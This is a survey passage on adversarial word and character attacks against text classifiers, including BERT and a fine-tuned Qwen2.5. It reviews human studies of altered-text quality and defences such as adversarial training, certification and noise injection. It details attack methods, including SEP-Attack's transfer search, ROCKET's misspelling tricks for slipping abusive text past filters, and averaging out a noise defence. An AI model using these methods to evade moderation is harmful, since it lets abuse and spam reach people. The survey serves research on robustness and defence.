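| WordCNN, SST | 52.3% | 36.5% |
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), SST | 44.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (a language model), fine-tuned, SST | 42.0% | 37.5% |
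| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned, AG's News | 41.2% | 40.4% |

The benefit ranges from large to barely noticeable. Some attacks in the sequence are weak on their own. On fine-tuned Qwen2.5, VIWHard succeeded on 17.7% of SST sentences and TextHacker on 18.7%. Yet on Yahoo, a dataset of questions sorted into ten topics, the sequence succeeded on 56.5% of texts, while a sequence of the three attacks that had been strongest on MR succeeded on 49.5%. Those three mostly succeeded on the same texts, so the second and third added little.

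The 10% limit rules out any change to a sentence of fewer than ten words and allows only one change in a typical SST sentence. A text can satisfy both limits and still make no sense. One altered review that OASIS accepted begins "coldly are now two signs".

### Building the attack on other models

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target model by running the search on substitute models and hoping that the results transfer. With a single substitute, this works some of the time. Zang and colleagues used particle swarm search to alter SST sentences so that they fooled an LSTM, then gave those sentences to BERT. BERT classified 64.7% of them correctly, compared with about 90% of ordinary SST sentences.

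*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses four substitute models at once. To attack BERT, for example, it searches on two models related to BERT, along with an LSTM and a convolutional network. It combines the four models' scores using four different sets of weights, since nobody knows in advance which substitute most resembles the victim. For each set, it ranks the words by deletion and replaces them until the changes exceed the allowed limit. It then undoes the replacements that matter least to the attack until the text is back within the limit. Going over the limit first means the attack can correct a poor ranking.

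Ten repetitions for each set of weights produce up to 40 altered texts. The attack then makes more small changes to each text and checks whether it still fools the substitute models, because a text that works only in one exact wording is less likely to fool an unfamiliar model. The attack sends the ten best texts to the victim model and succeeds if any of them changes the prediction.

| BERT on | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Best query-based attack, 100 queries | TextFooler, 100 queries |
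|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 63.1% | 47.1% |
| AG's News | 58.8% | 40.5% | 18.8% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 45.9% | 14.8% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 45.4% | 7.1% |

The comparison on long texts favors SEP-Attack because TextFooler would use up its 100 queries before it had finished ranking the words of an average IMDB review. On MR, where the texts are shorter and 100 queries cover much more of the search, SEP-Attack leads the best query-based attack by only seven points. SEP-Attack also gets ten attempts at each text, so its success rate is higher than the chance that any one altered text transfers.

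The more elaborate parts of the method seem to contribute little. On AG's News, using random weights lowered the success rate from 58.8% to 57.3%, and skipping the selection of the most promising texts lowered it to 58.4%. The effect appears larger on Yelp, but the full attack's success rate there is 99.1% in this test and 93.0% in the main results. Most of the success probably comes from using several substitutes, searching them thoroughly and trying ten texts. The way the substitutes are searched clearly matters, because an earlier attack that ran TextFooler on a group of them had a success rate of only 19.1% on MR.

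Commercial sentiment classifiers were also vulnerable. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google Cloud's and 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud's. The best query-based attacks reached 37.1% and 59.8%, respectively, with ten times as many queries.

Ten queries take the attacker little effort and are hard for the victim's owner to notice. But SEP-Attack still needed about 21 seconds of computation for each AG's News item and 245 seconds for each Yelp review, and it had to start the search over with every new text. Another way to save queries is to keep a dictionary of substitutions that worked on earlier texts and try those first.

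## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

An altered text can pass an attack's own checks and change the classifier's answer, yet still seem to a reader like nonsense or the opposite of the original. Several teams have therefore asked people to judge altered texts. For TextFooler alone, the results range from near-total approval to near-total rejection, and much of that range comes from the teams asking different questions.

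### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues distinguish four kinds of conditions that an altered text may have to meet, and illustrate each with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text means the same as before | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
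| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect an alteration | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

An altered text can break one constraint and satisfy the rest. "Winter's day" is grammatical, natural and close to the original in spelling, but it changes the meaning. "Gonna" keeps the meaning, but it would surprise anyone who expects Shakespeare's English.

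Not every attacker needs all four. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs good grammar, but people who download a pirated PDF know that the uploader has altered the file and don't mind as long as the content is the same. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since a sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework could stand out in an academic paper.

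Software can measure overlap exactly by counting edits. The other three constraints depend on readers' judgment, but attacks use automatic checks instead, and these often fail. For example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which breaks the meaning constraint. It also changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick" and "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

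### One attack, several questions

In the earliest of these human studies, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave crowd workers 600 news items, half of them altered with HotFlip's misspellings, and asked for the topic of each. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the original items and 85.71% on the altered ones. This is good evidence that the misspellings left the correct label intact, but weaker evidence that they preserved the finer meaning, because a reader can miss several words of a news story and still see that it is about sport.

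TextFooler has been tested in more of these studies than most attacks have. The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about nine word-level attacks. The table shows what four teams asked about TextFooler's texts. The last column converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Year | Question | Result | From 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
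| 2019 | Which label fits this text? | Same label as the original: 92% on MR, 85% on SNLI | |
| 2019 | Is the altered text similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar? | 0.91 on MR, 0.86 on SNLI | 0.91, 0.86 |
| 2020 | Do the changes preserve the original meaning? (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 0.57 |
| 2021 | Does this one change preserve the meaning of the passage? (1 to 7) | 3.47 | 0.41 |
| 2023 | Is this text positive or negative? | Correct for 85.9%, compared with 88.8% of original texts | |
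| 2023 | Does the altered text preserve the original meaning? (1 to 4) | 2.47 | 0.49 |

The 2019 figures come from the original TextFooler study, in which two judges assessed 100 examples from each dataset. For the 2020 study, Morris and colleagues collected ten answers for each text and highlighted the differences between the original and altered versions. They decided in advance that an attack preserves meaning if its average score is at least 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler scored 3.28, closer to "Not sure". The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues scored only 2.70, perhaps because it doesn't check the similarity of whole sentences. However, the two attacks were also used against different models, as the genetic algorithm's texts had fooled an LSTM and TextFooler's had fooled BERT.

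Asking people how similar two texts are encourages high scores. The "sappy motorbike" sentence shares ten of its 13 words with the original and is about the same people and film, so a reader could reasonably call the two similar. Asking whether the changes preserve the meaning directs attention to the three words that differ. Crowdsourcing sites add to the problem by offering a ready-made form with a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", and Morris and colleagues warn that synonym attacks benefit from it.

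People can misunderstand even a direct question about whether a text keeps its meaning. In a trial run of the 2021 study by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because they judged whether both words fitted the sentence. The team added an explanation and then rejected workers who still gave strange answers to test pairs such as "help" and "hindrance".

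The wording doesn't explain the whole gap, because the studies also used different judges, datasets and victim models. But the 2023 survey found a similar split within a single study. Its participants labeled TextFooler's texts correctly almost as often as the originals, but rated how well they preserved meaning at about the middle of the scale. A sentiment label has only two values, so a text can lose much of its meaning and still be labeled correctly.

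### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked DistilBERT classifiers trained on film and customer reviews, using TextAttack's versions of the attacks. They showed each participant five altered texts mixed with five originals, none longer than 50 words, and asked what sentiment each text expressed and whether a computer had altered it. Participants later compared altered texts with their originals. The table leaves out two of the nine attacks, which had results close to TextFooler's on the first measure.

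| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| Genetic algorithm (a faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm with HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
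| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

BAE and CLARE take their new words from masked language models, and their texts were among the least suspicious. But readers gave those texts the original label only 55.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance with two labels. This would be expected if many of the replacements fit the sentence but reverse its judgement.

Readers suspected 60.3% of the altered texts, but also 21.4% of the originals. In the texts they suspected, they found only 45% of the altered words, and 52% when they knew how many to look for.

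Oddly, the paper reports that readers were more suspicious of texts without grammatical errors, and that they noticed fewer errors as an attack changed more words. It concludes that grammar doesn't explain suspicion. A simpler explanation is that someone reversed the answers. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the published figures count "yes" as an error, then readers actually suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct. That would also explain why CLARE appears to have the most errors when readers see its texts alone but adds the fewest when they can compare them with the originals.

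### How suspicious is suspicious?

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) measures how sure readers are that a text was altered, which a yes-or-no question can't show. It reports 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it, with no alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The original sentences averaged 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42. TextFooler's sentences averaged 2.24, not clearly different from the originals, while BAE's averaged 2.68.

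The share of texts counted as suspicious depends on the cutoff. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, readers suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. If anything above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. Tonni and colleagues note that the second cutoff gives 69% for altered and original texts combined, which is closer to the 60.3% in the earlier survey. That comparison is misleading because the 60.3% covers only altered texts. With either cutoff, the share suspected is ten points higher for altered texts than for originals, compared with 39 points in that survey.

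The questionnaires may explain some of this difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about grammar and clarity just before they asked about alteration, which could have made people read more critically. Readers' expectations also matter. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the sentences were altered, the average score for the originals rose from 2.05 to 2.42, the same score that altered sentences had received without the warning.

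The two studies also disagree about which attacks look worst. BAE produced the most suspicious texts of the four attacks in the 2025 study but some of the least suspicious of the nine in the 2023 survey, and Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why. Individual readers disagree too. In the 2020 data, five of ten judges thought a computer had altered the phrase "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue", which a human reviewer had written.

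Automatic measures of overlap cannot replace these ratings. BLEU, a standard score for how many word sequences two texts share, had a correlation of only −0.057 with suspicion. A sentence can share nearly all its words with the original and still contain one word that makes readers suspicious. Tonni and colleagues trained a model on their ratings to predict suspicion, and showed that an attack can use the model's scores to choose less suspicious changes.

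### TFAdjusted: the same search with stricter limits

Having found that TextFooler often changed the meaning, Morris and colleagues built a version with stricter constraints, called TFAdjusted. It keeps TextFooler's search but uses readers' judgements to set the limits:

1. People rated whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From their answers, the team raised the minimum similarity between the words' counter-fitted embeddings from 0.5 to 0.9.
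2. With that limit in place, the team generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99. On average, readers agreed that the texts made at 0.98 kept their meaning, so the team chose that value.
3. LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, rejects any change that adds an error it can detect.

The 0.98 isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's own sentence threshold, because TFAdjusted uses a different encoder, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity.

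The new limits raised the average rating for preserved meaning from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR and from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, though on Yelp it only reached 3.94. They also made altered sentences harder to tell from originals on MR, where readers were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%.

But the attack now rarely succeeded. The table gives its success rates against BERT, including the rates when the team removed one constraint at a time.

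| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without word limit | Without sentence limit | Without grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The limit on word similarity lowers TFAdjusted's success rate the most, probably because few words are similar enough to meet it, so TFAdjusted often has no substitutes to try. Without this limit, its success rate on IMDB is slightly higher than TextFooler's, even though the other two constraints still apply.

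Morris and colleagues printed TextFooler's attempts on ten MR sentences. TFAdjusted succeeded on only one of them, replacing "clever bits" with "clever traits" where TextFooler had used "clever smithereens". In another case, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned BERT's prediction from negative to positive. No reader would change the label because of that edit, so this is a real classifier error.

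### What the automatic checks miss

Automatic checks remain the usual way to judge an altered text. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which attacks classifiers without querying them, measures quality by sentence-encoder similarity, a language model's estimate of fluency and the number of added grammatical errors. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, also reports a similarity score. Several rival hard-label attacks lowered accuracy on SNLI more than RL-ATTACK did, but their texts were less similar to the originals.

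These measures can give high scores to the wrong replacements. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, by Chiang and Lee, tested how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Word similarity scored 0.98 against antonyms, which counter-fitting deliberately pushes away from the original word, but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, worse than chance, because a form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than any true synonym is.

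A stricter word limit therefore favours changes like "film" to "films" or "compare" to "compares". The grammar checker misses most of the ungrammatical changes. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to a wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence. TFAdjusted's official rate of zero grammatical errors is partly circular, because the same tool filtered the texts and counted their errors. This weakness in the grammar checker probably also explains why removing it had little effect.

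LanguageTool is still useful for showing how unnatural the unfiltered texts are. It flagged more errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's than in the originals. Some were mistakes that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". Across 3,115 pairs of texts, errors of this kind rose from 25 in the originals to 328 in the altered versions.

An attacker can look directly for weaknesses in sentence encoders. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the similarity constraint by replacing words with their antonyms and looking for versions that the encoder still rates as very similar to the original.

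Even with better checks, these attacks would have few good replacements to choose from. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news items, using software to identify each word's sense. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense and 3.8% were other forms of the same word. For the words that TextFooler had changed, they examined the 30 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, and 27.22 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor related forms according to WordNet.

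These counts reject some replacements that a reader would accept. WordNet draws very fine distinctions between senses, so words listed under different senses can sometimes replace each other, and software often picks the wrong sense. A word can also be a fair replacement in a particular sentence without being a synonym in WordNet. Still, the counts help explain why readers were so unimpressed.

### Was BERT ever as fragile as it seemed?

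In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning of the original text.

Those figures come from ratings of individual word changes, not whole texts. For each of four attacks, the team showed workers 100 changed words in context, one at a time, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. A change counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 out of 7, or "Somewhat Agree". About 24% of TextFooler's changes met that threshold, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BAE did worst even though it had the strictest limit on sentence similarity.

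They then assumed that a text is valid only if every change in it is. If a share q of an attack's changes is valid and a text has i changes, the chance that all of them are valid is qⁱ. The overall estimate is

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words. With q = 0.24, a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has about 6%, and a text with three has about 1.4%. Averaging over the actual numbers of changes gave about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

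The formula treats the changes in a text as independent, but they probably aren't, because some texts contain many words with good synonyms and others contain few. In the extreme case, if 24% of texts had only valid changes and the rest had none, 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they changed. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, generous, because readers are likely to judge several changes together more harshly than each one alone. Both effects seem plausible, and there is no way to tell which is larger without ratings of whole texts. The estimate is a rough sign that few of these texts keep their full meaning.

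Another, larger problem with using the figure to defend BERT is that a change can alter a text's meaning without altering its correct label. "Clever smithereens" is a bad replacement for "clever bits", but it doesn't turn a negative review into a positive one. In the 2023 survey, readers gave TextFooler's texts the correct sentiment 85.9% of the time, which isn't significantly different from the rate for the originals. The classifier had mislabelled all the altered texts. Most of TextFooler's successes on sentiment therefore seem to be real mistakes by the classifier, although the English is strange. The case for BERT is much stronger against BAE and CLARE, since people could hardly recover the original labels of those texts either.

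The low success rates under strict limits show only that a particular search found few acceptable changes in a particular list of words. The limits also discard some good changes. Hauser and colleagues point out that readers accepted some replacements with similarities well below the thresholds in TFAdjusted. Berger and colleagues say that constraints this strict prevent meaningful research on attacks. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to "current synonym substitution attacks" and leave open how BERT would handle careful paraphrases of whole sentences.

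The early success rates therefore greatly exaggerated how often true synonyms fool BERT. They were much closer to how often BERT fails on odd wording that a reader can still understand. These criticisms hardly apply to misspellings, which are a separate weakness, because a reader who recognises the intended word recovers the original meaning exactly.

### What a real attacker needs

All these studies assume that a good attack should leave the text natural, or at least faithful to the original. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) reject that assumption for security. Someone who posts abuse or sends spam wants to get the message past the filter and doesn't care if readers can see that the text has been tampered with. On this view, the attacker needs to preserve the harmful content and use few queries, while fluency and small edits are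 secondary.

To imitate such people, Chen and colleagues built an attack called ROCKET from simple tricks. It adds harmless words such as "peace" to the start or end of the text, then inserts spaces or symbols into words, or deletes, swaps and replaces letters, until the filter's prediction changes. Chen and colleagues compared ROCKET with research attacks on a BERT classifier, giving every attack access only to the predicted label. Human judges rated how well the altered texts kept their harmful meaning, up to a maximum of 2. The success rates below are for a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, and the ratings are for toxic text in general.

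| Attack | Success | Queries | Harmful meaning kept (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug (heavier setting) | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

Word replacement tends to remove the insult from an abusive message, because the classifier usually relies on the offensive word and the attack therefore replaces it first. In one example, PWWS replaced a swear word with "bally" and "place" with "topographic". ROCKET instead puts a space in the middle of the swear word, which keeps the insult clear. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TextFooler and PWWS, which normally use the model's scores to guide their search.

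Giving up fluency didn't help much against spam filters. On two collections of emails, the best success rates for any attack were 2.2% and 6.5%. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on ordinary messages, and an email contains many more clues than a tweet. These results are for a single model, so they don't show that spam filters in general are safe.

Many attackers need to convince a person as well as get past the software. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of fake news in which an attack had changed names to "Slut Tower" and "Donald Hobo", which might fool a detector but would persuade nobody. Tonni and colleagues add fake reviews and phishing emails, since standard security advice is to look for bad writing. Chen and colleagues partly agree. They say that fluent spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants, and argue only that fluency should come second when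 the aims conflict.

That conflict may be weaker now, because a spammer with a language model can write a new, fluent message and has less reason to damage an old one. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) warns that AI-written spam can closely resemble human writing and may get past filters designed for cruder messages.

Attackers who alter abusive text can also copy changes that readers already know. *Perturbations in the Wild* takes its altered spellings from text that people have written, and its attack succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT. Both lay and professional readers judged that its texts kept their meaning better than those of TextBugger, which invents its own misspellings, and that its changes were harder to notice.

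## Defences against word and character changes

The owner of a classifier can train it on altered texts, try to prove that certain changes never affect its prediction, or make the attacker's search harder. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) reports that most published defences rely on training. Many defences that look strong against the attack their inventors chose are much weaker against an attacker who knows how they work.

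### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the original texts. Adversarial training lowers it on the most damaging altered version of each text. If θ stands for the model's parameters and S(x) for the allowed versions of x, the aim is to find the θ that minimises the average of

max J(θ, x′, y) over all x′ in S(x).

Finding that maximum means solving the same search problem as the attacker, and an exact method would have to solve it again for every text whenever the model changes. In practice, training uses a weaker, faster attack or reuses adversarial examples found earlier.

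HotFlip is fast enough to run throughout training. Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient per news item and made all the top-ranked flips at once, changing 20% of the characters. They then attacked the trained model with the full beam search, using only flips.

| Training examples | Error on unaltered items | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random flips | 8.60% | 95.63% |
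| With noise in the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's flips made the model slightly more accurate on ordinary news, but more than two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference between the search used in training and the beam search used in the attack. The beam search computes a new gradient after every flip, so it finds combinations that were absent from training.

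The gains are usually smaller with word replacement. When Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's altered texts to BERT's training data, its accuracy under attack on MR rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT for one pass through the original texts and four through texts altered by TextFooler.

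| Dataset | Unaltered texts: before | After | Under TextFooler: before | After | Under PWWS: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 83.7% | 80.5% | 5.5% | 17.7% | 12.2% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 81.0% | 78.5% | 11.6% | 43.2% | 18.5% | 45.0% |
| AG's News | 89.6% | 89.9% | 16.1% | 26.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% |

The training helped about as much against PWWS, which takes its synonyms from a different source, so the model had learned more than TextFooler's substitutions. Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings helped much less, raising accuracy on MR under TextFooler's attack to only 9.3%. Generating four times as many misspelled texts didn't make up the difference.

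Morris and colleagues got a larger gain in robustness but lost much more accuracy on unaltered text. Training an LSTM on SST with TextFooler's altered texts raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 2.23% to 29.63% and under BAE from 25.51% to 39.36%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered sentences from 77.30% to 61.85%. Its accuracy under HotFlip's word-level attack also fell, from 64.57% to 55.75%. That attack had done little damage before this training, so the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed any gain in robustness.

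### Why the gains differ so much

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues also added altered texts to BERT's training data for MR and found no significant gain in robustness. This seems to contradict Jin and colleagues, who reported a gain of seven points with a similar method on the same dataset. But that gain is modest, and chance differences between training runs could account for part of it.

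When the examples are generated probably matters more. Both of those experiments added one fixed batch of altered texts, which exposed weaknesses in the old model. The retrained model has somewhat different weaknesses, which a new search can find. The HotFlip, TextAttack and DistilBERT experiments kept generating new examples as the model changed, and all three had larger gains.

The large loss of accuracy in the LSTM experiment probably came from the training data. The training set had only 3,000 sentences, and after some initial training on the originals, TextAttack replaced them with altered versions instead of mixing the two. A small model trained mostly on distorted English will get worse at ordinary English. Altered texts that no longer fit their original label would reduce accuracy further.

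The gain in accuracy also depends on the dataset. The same procedure raised DistilBERT's accuracy under TextFooler attack by 32 points on offensive tweets and by 12 on film reviews (MR), so a result on MR alone is weak evidence of how well the method works on other datasets.

### Proving that no listed synonym works

Adversarial training can show only that particular attacks fail, whereas a certificate proves that no change in a stated set can alter the prediction. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) obtained such proofs with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP replaces each number in the input with a range wide enough to cover all the listed synonyms, then calculates how far the model's output could vary.

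Take the two-word review "dull film", where an attacker may replace "dull" with "slow" and "film" with "movie". Suppose each word has an embedding of two numbers. (The numbers are invented.)

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| slow | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| film | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| movie | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model adds up the first numbers, subtracts the second numbers, and labels the review negative if the result is above 0. "Dull film" scores (0.9 + 0.3) − (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.6. IBP checks the alternatives as follows:

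1. The first word's numbers lie between 0.6 and 0.9 and between 0.2 and 0.5. The second word's lie between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.1 and 0.2.
2. The first numbers therefore add up to between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second numbers to between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. The lowest possible score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. This is above 0, so no allowed replacement can change the label.

The four possible reviews score between 0.4 and 0.6. IBP's lower bound of 0.1 is too low because it combines the first number of "slow" with the second number of "dull", and no word has both. If the right label required a score above 0.2, IBP would fail to certify the review even though all four versions would still be labelled correctly.

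IBP is fast because it covers every allowed version of a text in one pass, tracking a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network. In a deep network these ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the model has to be trained to keep them narrow, usually by minimising the worst loss that the ranges allow.

This training can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered text. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares several defences on pre-BERT networks. On IMDB, IBP raised a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS from 0.6% to 75.9%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%. On Yahoo, the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM on unaltered questions fell from 74.7% to 54.3%.

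### Voting over random synonyms

SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, makes many copies of the input, replaces the words in each copy with random choices from their synonym lists, and returns the label that the model predicts most often. It needs only the model's predictions, not access to the network's internals.

The proof depends on how much the synonym lists overlap. Suppose "dull" and "slow" have lists of equal length that share 90% of their words. Replacing "dull" with "slow" in the input then leaves 90% of the random choices as they were, so it can change at most 10% of the votes. If the attacker changes several words whose lists overlap by q₁, q₂ and so on, the winning label can lose at most a share of

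1 − q₁ · q₂ · …

of the votes. With two labels, a winning share of 95% and overlaps of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is at most 28 points. The label keeps at least 67% and still wins. A third change with an overlap of 0.7 would raise the possible loss to almost 50 points, and the certificate would fail. Because SAFER estimates the vote from a random sample, the guarantee is statistical, but more copies make it more reliable.

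SAFER works with BERT and other large models, for which IBP's ranges quickly become too wide, but it has to run the model many times for each prediction. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that BERT took 75 seconds to classify the IMDB test set on its own and 1,772 seconds with SAFER.

### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud instead limit how steeply the model's output can change. Their growth bound matrix M has an entry Mᵢⱼ for each output i and input number j, which is at least as large as the slope of that output with respect to that input anywhere in the allowed range. If a replacement changes the input numbers by δ, then

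|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

Training adds the sum of M's entries to the loss, which pushes the model towards gentler slopes. The bound can be looser than IBP's because it ignores the direction of each change. In the "dull film" example, every slope is 1 or −1, and switching to "slow movie" changes the four numbers by 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The bound therefore allows a drop of 0.8 from a score of 0.6, so it can't certify the review, although IBP can.

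The follow-up *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also bounds the curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change. It adds the term ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ||δₖ| to the right-hand side, where T holds the curvature bounds. The paper says this gives tighter certificates, but M already limits the slope everywhere, so for any given model the extra term can only loosen the bound. Penalising curvature might still make the model more robust by smoothing it.

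Both papers claim high "certified robust accuracy", 84.3% on IMDB in 2025 and 90.7% on Yahoo in 2026. But these figures are the models' accuracy under one attack, the particle swarm search with HowNet. They are not certified, because another attack might lower accuracy further. The only other measure in either paper is accuracy on unaltered texts, so neither reports the share of texts that the bounds can certify.

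The 90.7% also counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The model got 63.3% of unaltered questions right, so its accuracy under attack over all questions would be about 57%. The 2025 method scored 67.3% in the same comparison, apparently counting all the sampled questions. If so, the newer method did worse than the 2025 method on this test, not 23.4 points better.

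### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies only to the listed replacements. The experiments with growth bounds allow up to eight neighbours per word, while TextFooler considers 50, and a real attacker can use any word. The proof usually doesn't cover misspellings, insertions, deletions or a trigger placed in front of the text. Bouri and Saoud mention ARC, a method that extends IBP to other programmed edits, but say it works poorly beyond two substitutions.

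The guarantee also means only that the label stays the same under the allowed changes, not that it is correct, so a classifier that labels every review positive would pass any such certification. If a word's list of allowed substitutes includes its opposite, which is a risk with ordinary embeddings, the model can be certified only if its label stays the same despite a real change in meaning.

### Adding noise to confuse the search

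A defender can give the attacker unreliable feedback instead of making the model more robust. AdvFooler, by Hoang and colleagues, does this by adding a little random noise to the model's internal numbers at every layer, each time it processes a text. The noise rarely changes the prediction on an ordinary input, but it can disrupt a word importance ranking, which depends on small differences between scores.

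In the earlier example, "the plot is slow and the jokes are stale", deleting "slow" lowered the probability of the negative label to 0.71 and deleting "jokes" lowered it to 0.89. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two words will swap places in the ranking about one time in ten. Words closer in importance will swap more often, and the same noise affects the choice of replacements.

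The table shows results for BERT on IMDB, with TextFooler limited to changing 10% of the words. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that adds noise to the embeddings. RanMASK is similar to SAFER but hides random words instead of replacing them.

| Defence | Unaltered reviews | Under TextFooler | Queries per review | Seconds for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 11.9% | 439 | 75 |
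| FreeLB | 92.3% | 28.9% | 670 | 75 |
| RanMASK | 92.6% | 35.8% | 2,392 | 1,752 |
| SAFER | 92.1% | 50.5% | 1,262 | 1,772 |
| AdvFooler | 91.9% | 49.1% | 2,759 | 77 |

AdvFooler performs almost as well as SAFER, needs no retraining and adds hardly any computing time. It also combines well with other defences. On AG's News, adding it to FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2%.

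However, an attacker who knows about the noise can average it out. Sending each text 25 times and averaging the scores reduces the standard deviation in the example from 0.1 to 0.02, so "slow" and "jokes" would almost never swap ranks. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated queries would roughly recover the original ranking, but did not test such an attack. Their experiments allowed up to 50 queries per word, so an attacker could have ranked the words 25 times with half that budget. They also did not test attacks that run the search on a substitute model, which the noise does not affect.

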